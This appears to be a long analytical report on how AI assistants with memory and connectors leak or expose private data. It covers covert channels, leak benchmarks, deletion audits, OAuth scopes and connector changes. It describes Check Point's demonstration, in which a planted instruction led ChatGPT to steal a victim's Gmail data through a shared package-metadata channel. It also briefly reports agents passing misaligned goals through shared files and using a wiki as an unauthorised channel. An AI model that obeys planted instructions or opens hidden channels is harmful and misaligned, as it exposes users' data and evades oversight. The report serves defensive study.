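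When a model reviewed its own answer in the same context, contamination changed by anything from a 45% reduction to a 14% increase. Reviewing the answer in a separate call, without the contaminated context, reduced contamination on all eight models tested, by a median of 36.5%. Comparing the answer with reference answers from before the contamination worked best, with a median reduction of 100%, but few working systems have such references. Checking who may bind a name is simpler, and Wang ranks it as the most important architectural change.

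### Covert channels

An administrator who knows about a registry can inspect it, but two sessions can also communicate through something that nobody regards as a place for messages. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it passed nothing to the program's owner, which is the confinement problem. Lampson points out that the customer can see a wrong answer but usually has no sign of a leak.

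In some of Lampson's examples, a program leaks data simply by writing it to a file in its owner's directory, or by keeping it in its own memory until the owner calls the program. Other examples don't use a file's contents. If a system doesn't let one program write to a file while another reads it, a program can signal by opening and closing the file. A second program tries to open the same file, and whether it succeeds conveys one bit. Two more files act as clocks to coordinate sending and receiving. A program can also signal by varying how heavily it uses the computer, while the second program measures how much everything else slows down.

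Lampson used the term covert channel only for paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the system. He classed shared storage separately, along with legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, which could hide a few bits in its amount. *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) widened the term to anything that carries information but that people don't normally view as a data container, such as file locks. This wider meaning fits assistants better because their tools have many small fields for labels, status and settings.

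Ruth's notes folder is an ordinary, or overt, channel. People set it up to exchange text, its sharing settings list who can read it, and she can remove a partner from that list. A covert channel between two accounts exists without either owner's agreement and does not appear in any sharing settings, so a review of permissions would miss it.

A recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes two processes that communicated through the way the computer moved pages of memory. Text that somebody typed into one process appeared in the other a little later, with an occasional wrong letter. The author concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel."

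### The package service in ChatGPT

In September 2026, the security company Check Point described a channel of this kind between ChatGPT accounts. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) names Alexey Bukhteyev as the lead researcher. ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are isolated environments. Containers of different accounts could not contact each other or access the internet directly. But code often needs additional software, so OpenAI let the containers download packages from an internal service.

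The service also let containers attach text or other data to a package as metadata. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point's finding that a container in one account could read what a container in another had written moments earlier. Check Point called the result a "shared clipboard". Longer data had to be split into pieces.

From their own account, the attacker left a task in the metadata. An instruction in the victim's conversation made ChatGPT look for the task and carry it out with the victim's permissions. ChatGPT then put the result in the metadata, where the attacker collected it. In the demonstration, the result was email data from the victim's connected Gmail account, while the victim saw a normal answer to an ordinary question.

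The attack required getting the first instruction into the victim's conversation. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained the instruction, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that another person has configured) with the instruction in its settings. Once the instruction was in the conversation, the attack needed only one ordinary message. A stranger with only Ruth's email address could not have started this attack, whereas the calendar attacks on Gemini needed little more than an email address.

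How much the attacker gained depended on which services the victim had connected. If there were none, the attacker could get only what was in the session. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026), an automated summary of Check Point's report, mentions conversation history, files and email. The case is another confused deputy, which Check Point calls a "coerced insider". As with ZombieAgent's email, the attacker could presumably change the task later.

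The package metadata meets Kemmerer's four conditions for a storage channel. The sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and they must have some way to start the exchange and keep it in order. The planted instruction met the last condition. Kemmerer noted that the sender could be a malicious program working without its user's knowledge. In ChatGPT's case, the sender was a legitimate assistant that had followed the planted instruction.

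The channel was no longer available when Check Point finished its report. According to eSecurity Planet, OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the instance of the package service. The coverage describes a demonstration and mentions no real victims. eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which makes connected apps get approval before they act. An approval request to search Gmail would look odd to Ruth if she had asked about the weather, but much less odd if she had asked about her mail.

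### What isolation has to cover

OpenAI had blocked the obvious routes between containers, but it had also given them all a service that they could write to and read from. Let W(a) be everything that session a can change and R(b) everything that session b can observe. Information can pass from a to b if

W(a) ∩ R(b) ≠ ∅

that is, if the two sets have anything in common. Check Point's attack needed an overlap in each direction, one for the task and one for the result. To isolate two accounts, a provider has to remove the overlap for every pair of their sessions, across every service that both can reach. A firewall between the containers covers only one of those services.

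Kemmerer's method for finding overlaps begins with a table. Each row is an attribute of a shared resource, such as a file's contents or whether the file is locked, and each column is an operation. The analyst marks whether each operation reads or modifies each attribute, then adds indirect effects. Suppose a nightly program reads Ruth's notes and writes a search index. A session that can read only the index can learn something from the notes, so the table must mark reading the index as also reading the notes. Kemmerer says the method raises confidence that the list of overlaps is complete but doesn't guarantee it.

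Lampson proposed that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. Package services, caches and registries are easy to overlook because developers treat them as part of the infrastructure. Under Lampson's rule, each must either have the same restrictions as the container or be trusted not to pass data on.

Blocking one route may also shift data to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals through the agents' standing instructions. When the researchers disabled the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. eSecurity Planet mentions another case, in which OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as an unauthorised communication channel.

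Providers can keep some services shared. For a package service, it might be enough to let containers download software but not write metadata, since installing a package doesn't normally require changing its description. When sessions need to write, the provider can give each account a separate store or check who owns an entry before returning it. The survey cites MemLeak, an experiment with invented users in which one user's search could return another's entries from a common store. Separating the store, filtering by owner during the search, and checking ownership afterwards each blocked the leak.

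Where complete separation is impractical, Kemmerer suggests measuring how many bits per second a channel can carry and then deciding whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. A channel that depends on system load may be slow enough to ignore if the secret is the contents of a mailbox, but not if it is a short password. The package metadata could hold whole pieces of text, so adding noise would have been a poor remedy.

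Separating tool state by account would probably have prevented both the exposure at Asana and Check Point's channel. It does not protect Ruth's Thursday session from her Monday session, because both run under the same account and she wants them to share their work.

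## Private information that crosses sessions without an attack

Information from Ruth's Monday session can also do harm in a later session even if nobody has planted anything. Suppose she keeps one calendar for work and private life, and it shows an appointment at a fertility clinic every Thursday afternoon. On Monday she asks the assistant what she has on this week. It reads the calendar, lists her appointments, and saves a memory that Ruth is at the fertility clinic on Thursday afternoons. The following week, a client wants to visit a building site on Thursday at three, and Ruth asks the assistant to draft a reply suggesting another time. The memory is already in the model's context, and the assistant writes that she has an appointment at the fertility clinic and asks whether Friday would suit.

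Every part of the system worked as intended. The calendar returned events that Ruth is allowed to see, the memory feature stored a regular commitment, and the model gave a polite reason for moving a meeting. Neither a guardrail that looks for hostile text nor a permission check would detect a problem. Ruth can still remove the sentence if she reads the draft carefully, but if she lets the assistant answer routine mail by itself, the client will receive the sentence before she sees it.

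### Contextual integrity

The clinic knows about Ruth's appointment, and she may have told her doctor and her family, so it isn't a secret in the ordinary sense. The usual framework for such cases is Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), these norms depend on the type of information, its subject, its sender, its recipient and the terms on which it moves (the transmission principle).

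| | Appointment | Work email |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | Date, place and kind of treatment | The same |
| Subject | Ruth | Ruth |
| Sender | The clinic | Ruth, through the assistant |
| Recipient | Ruth | A client |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to arrange treatment | Business correspondence, which the client may forward |

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the theory to almost the same case, in which health information from one conversation turns up in an email to a colleague. The paper calls this problem "contextual migration".

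The theory allows the assistant to remember the appointment. The same sentence would be appropriate in an email to Ruth's doctor, and the client could be told that she is busy on Thursday afternoon. The assistant therefore has to decide how much of a memory to share with each recipient, which it cannot do with a list of forbidden words. People also disagree about what is appropriate to share. Ruth might happily mention the clinic to a client who is an old friend. Any measured leak rate thus depends partly on who decided what counts as a leak.

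### How often models reveal remembered details

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this kind of decision. It has ten fictional people, each with about 147 personal details and about 46 writing tasks, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan. The model under test receives all of a person's details as memories and writes the message. In an average task, about 7 details belong in the message and 84 must stay out. The rest are debatable and don't count. GPT-5 decided which details belonged by playing three kinds of people, from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

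Each model wrote five messages per task. The violation rate is the share of details that appear in at least one message where they do not belong. Completeness is the average share of the necessary details that a message contains.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
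| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

A violation rate of 25.1% does not mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages contained a leak, because the measure takes the worst case for each detail across all the tasks. If a detail has a probability p of appearing in any one message where it does not belong, the probability that it appears at least once in n such messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an assistant has a 1% chance of leaking private information on each of 200 independent occasions, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks with one message each, and 25.1% with five messages per task. An assistant that rarely leaks information can still reveal a lot over a year of correspondence, although each recipient may see only a small part of it.

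GPT-5 was better at choosing the right subject than the right details. When it wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial details, but it also leaked 14.3% of the financial details it should have left out and less than 3% of the details from every other area of life. When the researchers added more details to memory that did not belong in the messages, violations rose steadily while completeness stayed about the same. An assistant that has worked for Ruth for years may therefore leak more than a new one running the same model.

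All these models are now old, and repeating the test is difficult. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) notes that a large part of the public dataset has no labels. To test newer models, *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) therefore used GPT-5.5 to generate new labels, at a cost of over $500. The violation rate was 2.6% for GPT-5.5, 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 51.0% for the small model Qwen3-4B. The leading models have probably improved, but these results can't be compared directly with those from 2025 because the labels and the judge are different. GPT-5.5 also had an advantage because it was scored against its own labels. Some of those labels are doubtful. For example, one treats it as necessary to tell a performance review committee about a perfect attendance record "since becoming sober".

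Training can reduce the leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a trained version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct still had a violation rate below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained model. These rates depend heavily on the test, since Tamber and colleagues measured 51.0% for a model closely related to the untrained one.

### Agents that gather the information themselves

CIMemories gives the model its memories directly, without connectors. Tamber and colleagues' own benchmark is closer to Ruth's assistant. In each case, an agent has five to ten memories about the user and the results of several tool calls, such as to a mailbox, calendar or customer database, and must write a message or post. People marked leaks and omissions in sample answers, 599 of them over the whole dataset, and two AI judges used these notes to assess new answers to 200 cases. The second figure in each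 cell below is for a prompt that also told the agent to consider the relationship between sender and recipient.

| Model | Leaked something private | Omitted something relevant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3%, then 14.5% | 18.3%, then 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.9%, then 21.1% | 17.3%, then 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1%, then 22.8% | 10.8%, then 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4%, then 30.3% | 36.1%, then 32.6% |

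In one case, the user wanted to ask a foundation for a grant and told the agent, GPT-5.5, to take the budget figures from the bank records. The agent included them, but also told the foundation the balance of the organisation's current account. The same tool had returned both.

The researchers kept only situations in which an agent had leaked something while the dataset was being built, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents leak in everyday use. The same caution applies to *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), which searched for ordinary requests that lead agents to share too much from calendars, messages and to-do lists. The 15 agents tested leaked in an average of 67.9% of the 117 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of the tasks, so an agent's skill at office work is evidently a poor predictor of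 how often it leaks. Each scenario takes place within one task and leaves out long-term memory, so the results are relevant to what the agent puts in Ruth's email but not to how the appointment reached that session. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues found violation rates from 15.8% to 50.9% in simulated company workflows.

Results are mixed on whether careful instructions help. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to share only what was necessary, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Goel and Gurevych had three models name the recipient, and the norms appropriate for that recipient, before writing. Among the tasks that the models didn't refuse, the share with a leak fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, while the share of all tasks with the required content rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Asking a model who will read the message may work better than telling it to share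 only what is necessary, though the studies also used different models and tasks. A separate filter that removed private items from finished drafts also cut leaks, but the share of messages with the required content fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the filter had no information about the task.

### Private facts that no single session contains

Ruth's memory is easy to recognise as sensitive because it names the clinic. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, describe a harder case. A user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third, the assistant reads in a public directory that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Each record is harmless alone, but together they show that the user will attend counselling there on that date. When the user later asks for a packing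 list for the appointment, the assistant may mention the counselling.

The researchers built 288 such cases and tested six memory systems, using the small model Qwen3.5-9B to write all the answers. They told the model not to volunteer private facts the task did not need, and counted a case as a leak if at least two of three answers stated the whole private fact. The leak rate ranged from 5.9% with LangMem to 13.9% with A-Mem. It was 22.9% when the model had the full text of all earlier sessions.

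LangMem's lower rate seems to come from forgetting. It delivered all the necessary pieces to the model in only 60.2% of trials, while A-Mem did so in every trial. When all the pieces arrived, the model stated the private fact in 13.8% of answers with LangMem and 14.4% with A-Mem.

A check when each memory is saved would not catch these leaks, because the later records and the later task do not exist yet. Even if an assistant asked Ruth to approve each memory, she could reasonably approve all three.

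### Connectors that pass data on

Information can also reach a new recipient before the assistant writes to anyone. A connector's operator receives the assistant's requests and may use another company's AI to answer them. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* covers all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and concludes that 189 of them (39%) appear to call a second AI service.

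PromptArmor assessed how likely each of the connectors' 7,517 tools was to pass requests on to another AI service, and flagged 386 as "highly likely" to do so. It describes no test of what the tools transmit. Such a test would be difficult for an outsider because the request to the other service starts on the operator's own servers. The title is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The company also sells monitoring of connectors, so it benefits from a high number. But many of the flags are plausible. The largest groups are tools that generate content (109), search by meaning (85), and summarise or answer questions (81), and most of these functions would be hard to offer without some kind of model.

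A connector counts towards the 189 even if only a few of its tools are flagged. The flagged tools are about 5% of the total, and Zoom's connector is on the list because of one of its five tools, which searches meetings. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to find the call where she arranged cover for her Thursdays. The assistant may add what it remembers and search for "cover during fertility treatment". According to PromptArmor, Zoom may send such a query to any of twelve outside companies that process data for its AI features. The query reveals the treatment even if the search finds nothing, so a read-only tool can still disclose private information.

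In contextual integrity terms, the recipient has changed, and probably the transmission principle too. Depending on its agreement with the operator, the second service may process the query in another country, keep it, let staff review it or use it for training. Ruth's own agreement is with the assistant's provider and perhaps with Zoom. An operator can also replace the model behind a tool without visibly changing the connector. The next section covers how connectors change after approval.

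### What deletion leaves behind

If Ruth notices the sentence about the clinic, she may want the assistant to forget the appointment. Disconnecting the calendar won't do this, so she has to delete the chat and the memory separately. None of these steps removes copies held by a connector's operator or a second AI service, and if the email has gone out, the client already knows about the appointment.

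Users may not be able to see everything an assistant remembers about them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited free accounts on five commercial assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each, worked these details into ordinary chats, and then deleted the chats but kept the assistants' memory. When they asked ChatGPT about each detail directly, it revealed more than its visible memory showed, and the difference was 31.3% of all the details. Claude showed no difference. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the details in their visible memory, but direct questions recovered 30.1% and 34.9% of them, respectively.

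The researchers then deleted the memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. The first column below covers direct questions after ordinary chats. The second averages these results with those from more manipulative questions and from accounts whose chats included pasted text with phrases such as "remember this".

| Assistant | Answers that revealed a deleted detail, direct questions | Average of all tests |
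|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 10.4% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 3.7% |

The revealed details included medical conditions, drug use and family estrangement. The researchers chose unusual values so that a model could not easily guess them, though a lucky guess is still possible for something like household size. The audit shows that an assistant can still use a detail two days after the user has deleted everything the product lets them delete. It cannot show where the data survived. It also does not prove that the details remain for good, because providers warn that deletion takes time to spread through their systems, and 48 hours may have been too short. All five assistants revealed something, but their ranking is less certain because the audit used only two invented people and free accounts.

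Jarin and colleagues also got Gemini to include remembered details in emails to an outside address, with a leak rate of 31.9%. They used prompts designed to draw the details out, so this figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary requests like Ruth's cause leaks.

### The value of remembering

An assistant that started every session without data from earlier ones would avoid most of these leaks but be much less useful. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model without any history revealed no private facts, but it declined all or part of the request in 53.1% of answers. With the six memory systems, it declined all or part in 5.6% to 10.0%. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 3, judges rated the answers 0.94 without history and 1.68 to 1.82 with memory. Memory helped less on a stricter measure, the share of tasks fully completed, which was 12.8% without history and 13.5% to 20.1%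 with memory.

Users notice the benefit too. Someone with a long-term illness, for example, may be relieved not to have to explain it again in every chat. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* summarises several studies of ChatGPT's memory in which people valued being remembered, but also felt a strain on their privacy and only partly knew what the assistant had stored.

Memory can also make answers worse without revealing anything to outsiders. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions about one area of life along with irrelevant memories from others. The irrelevant memories distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases. The benchmark also includes questions that a model can answer well only by using its memories. Performance on these questions was only weakly related to how well a model ignored irrelevant memories. GPT-5.2 had the fewest problems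 with irrelevant memories, while Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of relevant ones. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the distortion without losing much of the benefit of memory.

The harm depends partly on how much detail the assistant saves. A memory that Ruth is not free on Thursday afternoons would have been enough to answer the client, and it could not have revealed the clinic by itself. But it would be less useful when she wants help preparing questions for her consultant, because she would have to mention the treatment again.

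## What connector permissions limit, and how they change

How much an assistant can disclose also depends on what it can read and do. Suppose Ruth asks it to email the week's cost summary to the accountant. Google checks whether the connector's scope covers sending. The connector must offer a tool for sending, and the assistant's settings must let that tool run, with or without Ruth's approval. If the firm has a business plan, its administrator can block the tool for everyone. An action a goes ahead only if

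a ∈ S ∩ T ∩ U ∩ O

where S is the set of actions that the scope permits, T the set that the connector's tools can perform, U the set that the user's settings allow, and O the set that the organisation allows. One refusal is enough to stop the action. Allowing more at one layer has no effect while another layer still forbids it, so the administrator settings in Claude, as Anthropic explains, can only narrow what the connected service permits.

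A connector can usually reach no more than Ruth herself can. Anthropic mentions one exception, a custom connector with a shared credential, which can reach whatever that credential can. If someone set one up with the accountant's login, everyone who used it could reach the payroll file.

### Google's scopes for mail and files

Google defines a scope as a string that contains the name of an application, the kind of data and the level of access. These are the most relevant ones for an assistant:

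| Scope | What it permits | Google's class |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | Restricted |
| gmail.send | Send email for the user | Sensitive |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send email, but not delete it permanently without using the trash | Restricted |
| drive | See, edit, create and delete all files | Restricted |
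| drive.readonly | See and download all files | Restricted |
| drive.file | See, edit, create and delete only the files that the person uses with this app | Non-sensitive |

Google uses the class to decide how thoroughly to vet an app, with the strictest rules for restricted scopes. The class mainly reflects how much data an app can see, so sending mail is in a lower class than reading it. For prompt injection, whether a connector can both read and send mail matters more than the class. A connector with only gmail.readonly can bring a stranger's instructions into the session but cannot email anything out, while one with gmail.modify can also send email.

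Google's list has no scope that allows writing drafts but not sending them. If Ruth wants the assistant to prepare replies that she sends herself, the connector needs a scope that also permits sending, and a later layer has to block sending. The gmail.metadata scope shows only labels and headers, but headers include the subject line, where Nassi and colleagues put some of their instructions to Gemini.

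The choice between drive and drive.file determines which files the assistant can reach. With drive, an instruction in an email can lead the assistant to any spreadsheet Ruth can open. With drive.file, the assistant can reach the payroll file only if she has used that file with it. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request broad Drive access if their app only handles specific files. But searching the whole Drive requires broad access, so with drive.file Ruth could no longer ask the assistant to find a contract whose name she has forgotten.

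Google's *How to handle granular permissions* describes a consent screen where users can grant an app access to Calendar and refuse it access to Gmail. But they can't limit Gmail access to one folder or to this week's messages.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

The assistant's provider attaches a credential called an access token to its requests. Google limits how long each token lasts and accepts it only for the operations and resources in its scope, so a calendar token cannot open her contacts. An app that needs longer access can also obtain a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire.

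According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), ChatGPT stores a connector's refresh token in encrypted form, uses it to obtain a short-lived access token when a call needs one, and discards the access token almost immediately afterwards. Credentials never enter the model's context, which makes it much harder for an attacker to steal them through prompt injection. However, an attacker can use a token this way without stealing it, because the platform attaches the token to any call the model makes.

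The access token may expire before the session ends, but the refresh token usually lasts much longer. *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a draft submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards, notes that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on when refresh tokens expire, so each service decides for itself. A Google Groups thread, *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, quotes Google's reasons for a token to stop working, which include revocation by the user, six months without use, and a password change if the token covers Gmail. The end of a session is not one of the quoted reasons, and the six-month limit won't apply if Ruth uses the assistant every week.

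There is a practical reason for this. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* warns that users may have to sign in again if a server doesn't issue refresh tokens. If Ruth saw a new consent screen in every session, she would probably stop reading it, and a task that starts when an email arrives would have to wait until she returned to her desk. The drawback is that the agent ends up acting on old consent. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, points out that OAuth records consent only once, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the person never pictured.

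### Requests for further scopes under MCP

The current rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) date from July 2026. Under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, but servers that use it over the web should follow a common procedure.

Suppose the assistant connects to a server for Ruth's notes. The client's first request has no token, so the server rejects it and specifies the required scope, such as "files:read". The client finds the authorization server, which issues tokens, and opens a browser page where Ruth signs in and consents. It then repeats the request with the new token. If the rejection doesn't specify a scope, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Servers are supposed to advertise only the scopes needed for basic functions.

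Some days later, Ruth asks the assistant to add a line to the notes. The token covers only reading, so the server refuses again and names "files:write". The client now starts a step-up request, which takes Ruth through consent a second time. It asks for

S′ = S ∪ C

where S contains the scopes it requested before and C the scopes named in the latest refusal. The union prevents a fault that the software company WunderGraph describes in WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*. Its client did not keep earlier scopes when it asked for new ones. Each new token therefore lacked something that the previous one had covered, and the client had to ask for authorization again without end.

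The union also makes permissions accumulate. After a year, the connection may hold every scope that any task has needed, and the procedure has no step for giving one up when a task is finished. Step-up requests are still better than asking for every scope at the start, because a connector used only for reading never gains write access. But an injected instruction can also cause a step-up request. If the model tries to edit a file because of a stranger's email, Ruth sees the same consent page as if she had asked for the edit, and she may well approve it in the middle of other work.

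A step-up request also covers only scope. WorkOS's *MCP*, an article from a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a permission its user granted three hours earlier. The protocol has no standard way for the server to require users to confirm they are still present before such an action.

The rules are stricter about where a token works. The client must name the server it wants a token for, and each server must reject tokens issued for any other. The notes server therefore can't accept Ruth's mail token. But the model can still copy mail into the notes by reading an email with one valid token and writing its text to a file with another.

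### Tools, approvals and administrators

A connector can offer fewer operations than its scope allows. For example, a connector with the gmail.modify scope might offer only searching and drafting. Products separate tools that read from tools that write, but the labels come from the connector's own server. OpenAI asks developers to justify each label when they submit a connector for ChatGPT.

The user's settings determine what happens when the model calls one of these tools. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four options. "Always ask" requires approval even for reading, while "Allow read actions" requires it only for changes. With "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT approves some actions itself and may ask about or refuse the others. "Allow all actions" removes the additional approval prompts and is available only for some apps and accounts. Under the last two settings,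 some external write actions run without confirmation, although OpenAI's June 2026 whitepaper describes confirmation as required for such actions.

None of these settings changes what Google has granted. If Ruth makes the assistant ask before it sends mail, the token still permits sending mail, and she can undo the setting later without seeing Google's consent screen again. Approval can, however, be tied to a particular task. In shared channels, Anthropic's Claude asks the user for approval the first time a task needs one of their own connectors.

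Administrators have finer controls. In Claude, the owner of a business account can allow mail search but block sending for everyone, and members can't override this. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes similar controls over actions, and limits on content. An administrator of an Enterprise workspace can block shared drives, but not individual folders or files, and can exclude Outlook messages with a chosen sensitivity label.

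OpenAI also lets Enterprise customers restrict the values that a tool accepts, using rules it calls parameter constraints. One example lets the email tool send only to addresses at approved domains, and another lets the model search only messages from approved senders. Ordinary software enforces these rules, so they still apply even if the text of an email persuades the model to try to break them.

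### Which routes the limits close

Removing write access stops the assistant from planting content in a service. It does not stop an outsider from sending Ruth an email, because the outsider never needed her permission. The table applies the main limits to the routes described in earlier sections:

| Limit | Route it closes | Routes that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant cannot write to files | Copying a stranger's line into the notes | Text that partners type into shared files |
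| The assistant cannot write to the calendar | Leaving a summary of private meetings in a new event, as Gemini did in Miggo's demonstration | Hostile invitations |
| The assistant cannot send mail | Emailing payroll data to a stranger | Data in search queries, shared events and shared files |
| The assistant can open selected files only | Finding a payroll file that Ruth has never used with it | Instructions in the selected files |
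| The assistant cannot read mail | Instructions that arrive by email | Calendar entries, files, and anything already saved |

A connector's scopes don't cover assistant memory, so the table leaves it out. The provider runs memory itself, and OpenAI treats app permissions and Memory as separate settings. An assistant that can only read Ruth's mail can still save the scaffolding supplier's false account number to memory. It doesn't need permission to pay anyone, because Ruth makes the payment.

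Permissions leave the same gap in shared tool state. Asana's bug exposed data through a server that customers had properly authorised. Narrower scopes would have reduced how much data it could expose, but would not have fixed the bug. Permissions also don't stop the assistant from mentioning the fertility clinic in an email to a client, unless Ruth turns off calendar access or reads the draft before it goes out.

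Parameter constraints close more of these routes, but they also restrict legitimate use. If the assistant could search only messages from approved senders, it would never read the stranger's email, but it would also miss every enquiry from a new customer. Even then, a message from an approved sender can contain text that somebody else wrote. Limiting recipients is easier for a firm that sends its reports only to its own staff and accountant.

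### What a scope cannot express

In the May session, the stranger's line in the notes leads the assistant to open the payroll file and email the figures to a new address. Google receives a request to read a spreadsheet and then one to send an email, both with valid tokens, but no information that the stranger's line prompted them.

A scope doesn't record why the user granted access. Ruth granted access to the payroll file so that the assistant could check overtime, but the token also works for any other use of the file. Google advises developers to request a scope only when the user needs it, such as when they press a button to add a calendar event. This makes the purpose clear to the user who consents, but the token still doesn't record it.

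A scope generally doesn't specify a session either. Google has scopes for Gmail add-ons, small programs inside Gmail, that permit access to messages only while the add-on is running or the user is interacting with it, but the general mail and Drive scopes have no such condition. They also don't depend on what the assistant has read, so a request to send mail is still valid after a session in which the assistant read the payroll file. Rules that take earlier sessions into account need a record outside OAuth, which the next section covers.

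Scopes don't distinguish between authors. With gmail.readonly, the assistant can read a stranger's messages as well as the accountant's. Even drive.file, which comes closest to permission for a single item, covers the whole file. If an outside partner adds a paragraph to a file Ruth has selected, the assistant can read that paragraph too.

A scope's one advantage over the finer controls is that the service enforces it. A connector with the gmail.readonly scope can't send mail through Gmail, even if its operator adds a tool for sending mail and the model calls it.

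### Connectors that change after approval

Connector operators can add tools at any time, and many do. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors across both products from mid-May to the end of June 2026, and 931 of them (37%) changed in some way.

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
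| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began to supply instructions to the model | 283 |
| New OAuth scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained write tools | 21 |
| Single tools reclassified from read-only to write | 12 |

During the study, Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that can write rose from 3 to 10. OpenAI flagged four tools as destructive, meaning they can delete or overwrite something, up from none. An administrator who approved the connector at the start had assessed only a third of the tools it offered at the end.

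PromptArmor has a commercial interest in these figures too, and the article advertises its monitoring service throughout. The title's figure of one change every nine minutes covers both directories together. At that rate, a single connector changes once every 16 days on average, but that average is misleading because 63% of the connectors didn't change, while Datadog's alone had 310 changes. The kinds of change that PromptArmor lists add up to about 3,900, or one every 15 minutes, so the headline figure evidently includes other kinds.

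The 2,517 connectors in the denominator must include many that appeared during the study, because the two directories held 1,442 in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. PromptArmor could have watched some of the newer ones for only a short time, which would make 37% too low for connectors that were there throughout.

The count of 86 new scopes is the least certain figure. Dropbox's connector supposedly had no scopes at first, although three of its tools could already write. PromptArmor may have counted the scopes that a listing declares, in which case some of the 86 reflect fuller disclosure rather than wider access. The increases it reports for Slack, Brex and Dropbox alone total 57.

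Few read-only connectors gained write tools. PromptArmor found 16 in ChatGPT and 5 in Claude, which its other figures suggest was about 2.5% of the connectors in each directory that were read-only at the start. The change still matters, because an organisation may have approved such a connector because it couldn't change anything. Established connectors also gain write tools. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* describes the update that let Claude send and forward mail through Gmail.

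New tools were about twenty times as common as new scopes. If a connector asks for a scope that the user hasn't granted, the existing Google token won't cover it, and the user has to consent again. Google requires no further consent for a new tool that fits within a scope the user has already granted. A broad initial scope can therefore cover tools that don't exist yet. For example, a connector that starts with gmail.modify and a search tool can later add a sending tool under the same grant.

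Most changes are probably harmless or useful. Customers ask for new features, and a clearer description can help the model choose the right tool. PromptArmor doesn't report any attack or loss resulting from the changes.

### Instructions supplied by connectors

ChatGPT had only recently introduced the field that connectors use to supply instructions. Whatever an operator writes there goes directly into the model's context, along with the tool descriptions. The number of connectors using the field rose from four in the first week of use to 283 by the end of June. The rise was fast partly because the field was new.

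Most operators use this text to improve how the model uses their own connector, according to PromptArmor. But it can also affect what the model does with other services. Aleph's connector instructs the model to call a feedback tool whenever another tool returns a wrong, misleading or incomplete result. Suppose Ruth used a similar connector to analyse the payroll and one total came out wrong. The model might describe the error in its feedback and include the salaries that revealed it. PromptArmor raises this possibility but doesn't report that Aleph received any sensitive data.

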